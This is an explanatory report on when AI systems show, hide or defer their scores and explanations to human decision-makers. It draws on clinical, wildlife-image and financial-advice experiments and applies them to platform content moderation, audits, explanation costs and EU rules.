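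The clinicians read about real hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. For each disease, the clinician estimated how likely it was and decided whether to give the standard treatment. An AI used the patient's X-ray and records to score each disease from 0 to 100.

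Every clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to use a version that sometimes replaced a score with the message "the model defers to you". A clinician in the second group might see scores for heart failure and COPD but none for pneumonia.

The researchers, who already knew the right diagnoses, hand-picked which scores to hide instead of measuring the AI's uncertainty. They chose 28 of the AI's 135 predictions, and the AI was right on only 10% of those 28. The study therefore tests how people react to near-perfect hiding. A real trigger would hide more good predictions and show more bad ones. The table gives the results for treatment on those 28 predictions, with the clinicians' ratings of how difficult the cases were.

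| | No AI | Score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated patients who didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Difficulty (1 = not at all, 4 = very) | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

Showing the wrong scores reduced accuracy by 12 points. Hiding them recovered 5 of those points, and the remaining 7-point gap could be due to chance. For diagnosis, hiding the scores recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

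The types of error changed more than the average shows. With the scores hidden, clinicians gave unnecessary treatment about as often as they did without AI, but they failed to give 42% of the treatments patients needed, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant increase. Missed diagnoses also increased, from 39% to 46%, though this could be chance.

Jabbour and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Clinicians may have taken "the model defers to you" to mean that the disease was absent, even though everyone in that group had to pass a quiz checking that they knew it didn't. They may have focused on the diseases that still had scores. Or the message may have made them think more slowly and analytically, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. The last seems the least likely, since the median time spent on the survey was 20 minutes in the group with hidden scores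 and 19 in the other group.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or familiarity might account for part of any change. The comparison between hidden and visible scores doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned those groups at random. The two groups missed almost the same share of treatments (42% and 41%), so the study shows clearly that hiding wrong scores didn't fix the problem of missed treatments, though it is less clear that hiding them caused it. On the diseases where the AI was mostly right, missed treatments became slightly rarer in the second part, which counts against a general drift towards treating less.

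Clinicians who had used AI at work seem to have coped better with hidden scores. Their rate of missed treatments rose from 35% without AI to 37% when scores were hidden, while the rate among those who had never used it rose from 30% to 43%. The difference suggests that people can learn not to read a blank as a "no", but the researchers didn't test it, and only 37 people in the hidden-score group had used AI at work.

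Together, the two studies suggest a display that neither tested on clinicians. The system could fill the blank by pointing to the relevant findings, such as a shadow on the X-ray or a laboratory result, without interpreting them. That would keep the disease in the clinician's mind without giving them a verdict to follow. This is only an inference from fact-checking, and the evidence might add less for clinicians because they already have the X-ray and laboratory results.

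### What a missing score tells people

People may also infer how hard a case is from whether help is shown or hidden, but the difficulty ratings are only a hint of this. Ratings rose from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 with hidden scores, as the researchers had expected. But this is a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, they didn't test its significance, and the ratings of the two groups with AI overlap within their margins of error. Even 1.27 is close to "not at all difficult", although many of these decisions were wrong.

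An older experiment on wildlife photographs gives better evidence. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), 198 people looked at 80 pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and judged whether each contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80 because its score fell in a range where it was unreliable, but the participants didn't know this. They saw only the message that the AI had deferred on a random quarter of the pictures, only its prediction on another quarter, both on another, and neither on the rest.

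People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. The message contained no information about the animal and appeared on pictures no harder than the others, so the 3.5-point gain must come from how people reacted to it. Bondi and colleagues believe that people inferred the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, but they couldn't check this because they didn't record how long people took.

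Showing people the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy, as it later did with fact-checkers and clinicians. They averaged 57.8% on pictures with a prediction and 60.2% on those without. People and the AI tended to fail on the same pictures, so people were usually already unsure when they saw a wrong prediction. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell to 41.9% with the prediction alone, below the 50% expected from guessing.

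Some of the 3.5-point difference may be a loss on the pictures without the message rather than a gain on the pictures with it. Everyone saw both kinds, so people may have assumed that the AI found the pictures without the message easy, and looked at them less carefully. Separating the two effects would require a group that never saw the message, which the experiment didn't have.

### Help that comes and goes

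People's reactions may change as they use a system for longer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight financial decisions, such as which credit card to choose. For some participants, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers told this group that the AI would advise when it judged its input beneficial, but it actually withheld advice at random. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone, always recommending a good option that the person hadn't picked.

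Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 38.2% of decisions changed to match the advice if the AI had always given advice, and 53.3% if it had sometimes withheld it. Everyone else took the advice slightly less often if the AI had sometimes withheld it (68.1%, compared with 73.4% if it had always given advice), though that drop could be due to chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether advice seems more valuable when it is rare, and found no sign that the AI's silences raised the self-rated experts' confidence in its recommendations. They think the silences spared these experts some of the effort of comparing the AI's opinion with their own, and the experts did report less mental effort. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort explains only about 2 of the 15 points, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

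For a moderation team, this suggests that experienced reviewers might pay more attention to explanations if they didn't see them on every post. But the AI withheld its advice as well as its reasons, and withholding only the reasons may not have the same effect. Its advice was also always good, so accepting more of it could only help. If a classifier makes mistakes, reviewers who have become more receptive to it may accept more of those too.

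### Reviewers who learn the trigger

None of these studies followed people long enough to see whether they work out what activates a trigger. We can only infer what would happen if they did, but the experiments and some arithmetic narrow the possibilities.

When an AI shows nothing, the blank can have opposite meanings. The clinicians' system hid its output on cases where it was likely to be wrong, so a blank should have made them more careful. Under the *BiasX* proposal, the system shows explanations on hard posts, so a blank marks an easy one. Carton and colleagues' crowdworkers took a lack of highlights as a sign that a comment was harmless, and the clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that a disease was absent. If reviewers tend to read blanks as reassurance, that is dangerous under either policy, because some hard cases will always end up without help.

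In the earlier queue of 1,000 posts, the detector that catches 70 of the 100 hard posts leaves 840 posts without an explanation. Only 30 of those 840, or 3.6%, are hard. A reviewer who learns this has good reason to speed up on posts without an explanation.

With expert explanations, that trigger added 5.2 correct decisions. If the explanation also makes people concentrate, and this raises accuracy on the 70 hard posts by another 3.5 percentage points, as the message did on the wildlife pictures, it adds about 2.5 more correct decisions. But a drop in accuracy of just 0.9 points on the 840 unexplained posts would cancel both gains. By the rule of thumb used for pilots, detecting a drop that small would take about 26,000 decisions on such posts in each group, so a team could easily lose everything the trigger gains without noticing.

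If explanations were also added to some randomly chosen posts, reviewers would still be tempted to relax on the rest. An explanation would be a weaker sign that a post is hard, but a post without one would be just as likely to be easy as before. One way to remove the signal is to let the model decide the posts it is confident about, so that people see only uncertain posts, all with the same kind of help. The fact-checkers in the first test of the nine displays worked much like this. The drawback is that no reviewer sees the model's confident mistakes.

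A platform that wants people to review everything can at least measure whether moderators become careless when a post has no explanation. It could mix hard posts with known answers into the unexplained ones, since carelessness should do the most damage on hard posts. It could then compare the accuracy of moderators who work with the trigger to that of moderators who never see explanations. If carelessness lowered accuracy on these hard posts by 3.5 percentage points, about 3,300 decisions on them in each group would be enough to detect the drop.

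## Content moderation at platform scale

Large platforms already use software to decide many of the posts it can classify confidently. This removes many easy posts before moderators see them, so a rule that shows explanations only on hard cases has fewer easy cases left to exclude. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes the most useful account of this process.

### From post to decision

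Software checks new posts against Meta's rules. *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a system in which the software removes posts that are extremely likely to break the rules, and less certain cases go to human reviewers. A 2024 description from Meta lists three factors that decide which posts reviewers see first: how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules.

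Each moderator works through a queue. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, if the software can't tell whether a post is bullying, for example, the post goes to people who know the language and the policy, and they can pass it on to specialists. Moderators sometimes get background on a word, such as a slur that some people use about themselves with pride. According to Meta's notes on training, moderators' software also highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, and defines certain words. These aids give moderators information about the post's language, not the classifier's reasons, and resemble the fixed list of toxic words that Carton and colleagues tested.

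Users can appeal a decision. Meta also has people relabel samples of the posts it has acted on, to estimate how often its decisions were right.

TikTok also relies heavily on automation. In the second half of 2025, it acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU before a person had reviewed it, and it later confirmed that 97.6% of those decisions were accurate (Mobile Marketing Reads, *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, 2026).

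### Meta's changes in 2026

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use newer AI systems for more of its content moderation and rely less on outside contractors. The systems use large language models, and the contractors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta (2026) said people would still make the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. In an early test, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to switch only when the new system consistently outperforms the old one.

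Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that language models have already replaced about half of all requests for human review, and that Meta plans to reach 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell 23%, from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in its next report, according to Social Media Today (2026).

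Meta says its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. But in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, one insider complains that the models still remove or hide harmless posts, and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. In November, employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed. Drawing on the same interviews, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that some teams have half the staff they used to.

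Both sides could be right. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 60 on plain posts and 40 on posts that depend on tone or context. If the AI makes 35 mistakes on the same plain posts and 52 on the others, its total of 87 is 13% lower, but it makes 30% more mistakes on the posts that depend on tone or context. These numbers are invented, but they show why Meta can't answer the employees' criticism with an average. It would need to publish results by language and type of post.

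Meta's published accuracy figures also can't show whether people or software made better decisions, because they combine the two. Precision is the share of posts Meta acted on that did break the rules. At the end of June 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so roughly one in eleven of Facebook's enforcement actions was a mistake.

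Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a more favorable figure for late 2025, when Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. The two figures are compatible because Meta removes only a small part of what people post. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million.

Better outside evidence may become available. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has had early, confidential access to the new system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the board asks for advice on when such systems should send posts to human reviewers, how appeals should work and how to audit the results.

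### What deferral leaves for a trigger to save

In *BiasX*, GPT-3.5's explanations added 4.4 seconds per post, or about 1,222 hours over a million human reviews. The table shows how much of this time a perfect difficulty trigger would save, depending on the share of hard posts in the human queue.

| Hard posts in the queue | Explain every post | Explain only hard posts | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
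| 10% | 1,222 hours | 122 hours | 1,100 hours |
| 50% | 1,222 hours | 611 hours | 611 hours |
| 90% | 1,222 hours | 1,100 hours | 122 hours |

At $18 an hour, the trigger saves $19,800 per million reviews in the first row and $2,200 in the last. The $2,200 has to cover the cost of building the trigger and the cost of the hard posts it misses.

Deferral moves a platform down this table because it raises the share of hard posts in the human queue. Suppose that one in ten posts in the queue is hard, and that language models take over the easiest posts first. Once they have taken half of the queue, a fifth of what remains is hard. Once they have taken nine-tenths, everything left is hard if the sorting was perfect. If that nine-tenths wrongly included 30 of every 100 hard posts, 70% of the remaining posts are hard.

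A platform also can't use the same difficulty score both to choose which posts moderators review and to choose which of those posts come with explanations. The detector in the earlier queue of 1,000 posts flagged 160 as hard. If the score is used only to trigger explanations, moderators review all 1,000 posts and see expert explanations on the 160, which takes 11,288 seconds at the speeds in *BiasX*. If it is used as a deferral rule, moderators review only the 160, with the same explanations, and finish in 2,384 seconds. Choosing among the 160 requires different information, such as a prediction of whether the moderator will get the post wrong or whether the explanation is easy to check.

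Meta's queue also contains clear-cut posts, though. A blatant threat that is spreading fast scores highly on all three of the queue's factors. People also handle some decisions because the consequences are serious, even when the answer is obvious. A moderator who is about to report a clear threat to the police doesn't need a rationale to recognise it. A trigger could still save time by withholding rationales on such posts, and how much depends on how many of them reach reviewers.

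The *BiasX* proposal to show a model's reasons only on hard cases would have saved more under Meta's older system. Meta says its reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts users had reported, and often too much of it on posts that clearly broke no rule. A small website that still works this way has much more to gain from the proposal than Facebook does.

### A test with legal contracts

In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations with and without deferral. Participants with legal or administrative training read a confidentiality agreement and judged whether a statement agreed with it, contradicted it, or concerned something it didn't cover. The AI was a version of Flan-T5, a small language model from 2022, trained for this task.

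In the first study, people decided every case, with up to seven minutes for each. After a short delay, they could reveal the model's answer and confidence. Some then saw highlighted words or the training examples that had most influenced the answer. The researchers measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both false alarms and misses. The explanations made little difference. Without them, people scored 10.7 points below the model alone, compared with 9.6 with highlights and 10.0 with examples.

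The explanations may have made overreliance worse. When the model was wrong, people were right 26.9% of the time without an explanation and about 15% of the time with one. But the model made few mistakes, so each figure probably comes from only 25 to 30 judgments.

For the second study, the researchers tried to build a system that would send people only the cases the model had got wrong. Their best attempt, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, found 30% of the errors. Such systems found fewer errors when they were also given the highlights. The researchers therefore did without one and gave 43 people cases they knew the model had misjudged, with a warning that the model's answer was probably wrong.

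The highlights often led these people to the right part of the contract even though the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. DeepMind's fact-checking AI had the same weakness. But everyone in this second study saw some kind of explanation, so the study doesn't show whether explanations improve decisions on deferred cases.

People scored 34.2 on the cases the model had got wrong, partly because some of the official answers were wrong. One of the researchers rechecked 29 of these cases and changed 11 of the answers, which raised people's score on those 29 from 34.9 to 79.4. A platform that defers its hardest posts to moderators should expect the same problem when it measures how well they do on them.

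Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues prefer deferral mainly because it saves time. At 212 seconds a case, people would need 123 hours to review all 2,091 cases in the test set, but only 14 hours to review the 237 that the model got wrong. If people still scored 34.2 on those, the combined score would be 92.6, well above any score in the first study.

That estimate assumes a system that finds every error. If it finds only 30% of them, the same calculation gives 88.7 + 0.30 × 11.3 × 0.342 = 89.9, barely above the 88.7 for leaving everything to the model. The result would be lower still if the system also sent people cases that the model had got right. The case for deferral is stronger than this calculation suggests, because the sorting systems were old and the simple confidence threshold in the DeepMind study did raise accuracy. But deferral, like a difficulty trigger, depends on how well it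 estimates where the model is wrong.

### Appeals

Moderators see a more mixed set of posts in appeals, because users appeal decisions on clear violations as well as borderline posts. In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*).

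Users in the EU can take disputes over moderation decisions to an outside body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two other platforms (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In the year to March 2026, it reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that someone had reported as hate speech, and it disagreed with the platform in 70% of them (Euronews, 2026). People tend to pursue the disputes they expect to win, so the 70% is not an estimate of how often platforms are wrong overall.

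How often first decisions stand matters for what an appeals reviewer should see. In the DeepMind experiment, the AI had to be right more than about 74% of the time for its verdict and reasoning to help people more than its evidence alone. If those results carried over to ordinary appeals, where the first decision stands 70% of the time, reviewers would be right 74.7% of the time with the evidence alone and 73.7% with the verdict and reasoning. For the hate speech disputes, where the platform's decision stood only 30% of the time, the figures would be 68.6% and 57.3%.

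Moderation appeals aren't fact-checks, so we shouldn't rely much on the exact numbers. But an appeal is supposed to be a second look, and showing the reviewer the argument for the first decision makes the second one less independent. It seems better to show the reviewer the post, the rule, the context and any reply from the user first, and the model's argument after the reviewer has reached a view.

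### Audits

Audits also contain many easy posts. Meta's *Precision* explains that, to estimate precision, people label a sample of the posts Meta has acted on. Two people may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements. At a precision of 91%, about nine in ten of the sampled Facebook posts broke the rules, and many of those violations must be obvious.

Showing explanations only on hard posts could save moderators a lot of reading, but auditors shouldn't see the model's explanation before they label a post. Suppose the model is wrong on 9% of the posts it removes, and persuasive explanations lead auditors to accept 30% of those errors. The auditors will then report a precision of 93.7% instead of 91%. More persuasive explanations would inflate the reported precision further.

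Audit results can also change when reviewers label samples differently, even if the posts haven't changed. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of how much nudity and sexual activity appears on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better training and new procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. A platform that started showing explanations to its auditors could mistake their effect on the auditors for a change in the model.

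Precision also leaves out every violation that the platform didn't act on. For example, if a classifier is confident that the joke about Alabama is harmless, the post stays up, no moderator sees it, and it can't enter a sample of removed posts. Someone may report it, but software may handle the report too.

To find these confident errors, a platform has to check a random sample of the posts it left alone. This takes a lot of labelling because the errors are rare. If one in 1,000 of those posts breaks the rules, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 10 violations, but chance could easily make it 4 or 16. A sample of 100,000 will contain about 100, give or take 20. At 10.6 seconds a post, the unaided speed in *BiasX*, labelling the larger sample takes 294 hours and costs about $5,300.

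A platform can use fewer labels by sampling some kinds of post more heavily, such as posts with many views or on topics where people often use coded language. It then has to correct for the extra sampling, so if it checks one in 100 posts of some kind, each violation it finds there counts as 100. Every post must still have some chance of selection, including the ones the model is surest about.

Using AI to label the sample is cheaper but brings a similar risk. Meta said in March 2026 that it had started using AI to help measure how common violations are. If an AI auditor misreads the same jokes as the AI moderator, it will record those posts as harmless. People need to label at least part of the sample without AI help, and these labelers should include speakers of the languages in which employees say the systems do worst.

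Audits also have to run continuously. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of posts Meta wrongly took action on. An audit based only on the quarter's average could have missed most of the effect.

### The cost of producing explanations

Explanations take up reviewers' time, and some also take a lot of computing. Exact SHAP highlights require the classifier to score every combination of a post's words, and a 20-word post has more than a million combinations. A common shortcut is to add the words one at a time in a dozen random orders, which takes 12 × 50 + 1 = 601 runs of the classifier for a 50-word post.

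Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduce the number of model runs by training a second model to estimate all the word scores at once. Its estimates are sometimes bad, so another model predicts how far off each one will be. The system keeps the estimates that look reliable. For the rest, it runs the slower method and combines the result with the estimate. If a fifth of 50-word posts need the slower method, the average is about 121 runs per post instead of 601.

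Researchers used Toxigen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements written by a language model, to test a system that rates the reliability of quickly computed explanations. The half rated most reliable had an average error below 0.007, compared with 0.032 for all the quick explanations. The errors measure the distance from a full SHAP calculation, so the test shows that the system can identify inaccurate explanations, but not that more accurate ones help moderators.

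The rule also selects different posts than a rule based on difficulty would. An explanation produced with little computing can be bad for a post that is easy to judge and good for one that is very hard. A platform could use both rules, first deciding whether a moderator needs an explanation and then how much computing to use on it.

A language model may write out its reasons as part of making a decision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models released in October 2025 that anyone can download and run, takes a platform's written policy along with the post and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Once a platform has used such a model to classify a post, the reasoning costs nothing extra to produce, so g is zero in the rule for when to show an explanation, but t may be large. At 240 words a minute, 200 words of reasoning take 50 seconds to read, or 25 cents of a moderator's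 time. If a correct decision is worth a dollar, the reasoning has to raise accuracy by 25 percentage points to justify that time, so a moderator would need a much shorter version.

Even when a platform pays for rationales separately, reading them usually costs more than writing them. A million rationales cost $2,000 to generate at the earlier price of a fifth of a cent each, but $22,000 in moderators' time to read at 4.4 seconds each. Generating them becomes a serious expense only if the platform writes one for every post instead of just those that people review, which would cost $2 million for a billion posts. The platform should therefore decide which posts need human review before it generates any rationales for moderators.

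### Reasons for users and information for reviewers

European law distinguishes between the reasons a platform gives a user and the information it gives its own reviewers. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act covers the first. When a platform removes or restricts a user's post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, it must generally tell the user what it did, which facts and which law or rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision. The exceptions, such as the one for bulk commercial spam, don't include easy cases, so a platform can't limit these explanations to users whose cases are hard.

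Article 20 requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to let users complain about moderation decisions for at least six months after each decision. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform can't fully automate them. The article doesn't specify what the staff must see, so a platform may show them the classifier's explanation, hide it, or show it only on some cases.

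Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. The Act classes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring as high-risk, but not ordinary content moderation. It originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Even where Article 14 applies, it doesn't require an explanation on every item, but a company that uses selective explanation would still have to make sure its reviewers can interpret the output when no explanation is shown.

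There is also an argument for explaining hard cases that doesn't depend on accuracy. If careful people could disagree about whether a post breaks a rule, the user whose post comes down has more need of a reason than someone who posted an obvious threat. A recorded reason also lets an appeals reviewer see how the first moderator read the post, and it helps the platform treat similar posts alike. In the rule for showing explanations, this adds a benefit b:

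v × D + b > w × t + g.

If the explanation does not change accuracy, D is zero. Reading the explanation takes 4.4 seconds and generating it costs a fifth of a cent, so b must exceed 2.4 cents for the explanation to be worth showing. That is a low threshold for a disputed removal, and b is probably larger on hard posts than on easy ones.

When a moderator makes the final decision, the reason that matters to the user is the moderator's. A moderator who sees the model's rationale first may simply adopt it, even when it is wrong. The platform could instead ask moderators to name the rule and mark the words that broke it, then compare their answers with the model's. This takes longer than clicking "remove", so it makes sense to ask for the fullest reasons on the hard posts. Moderators can write these without first seeing the model's explanation.
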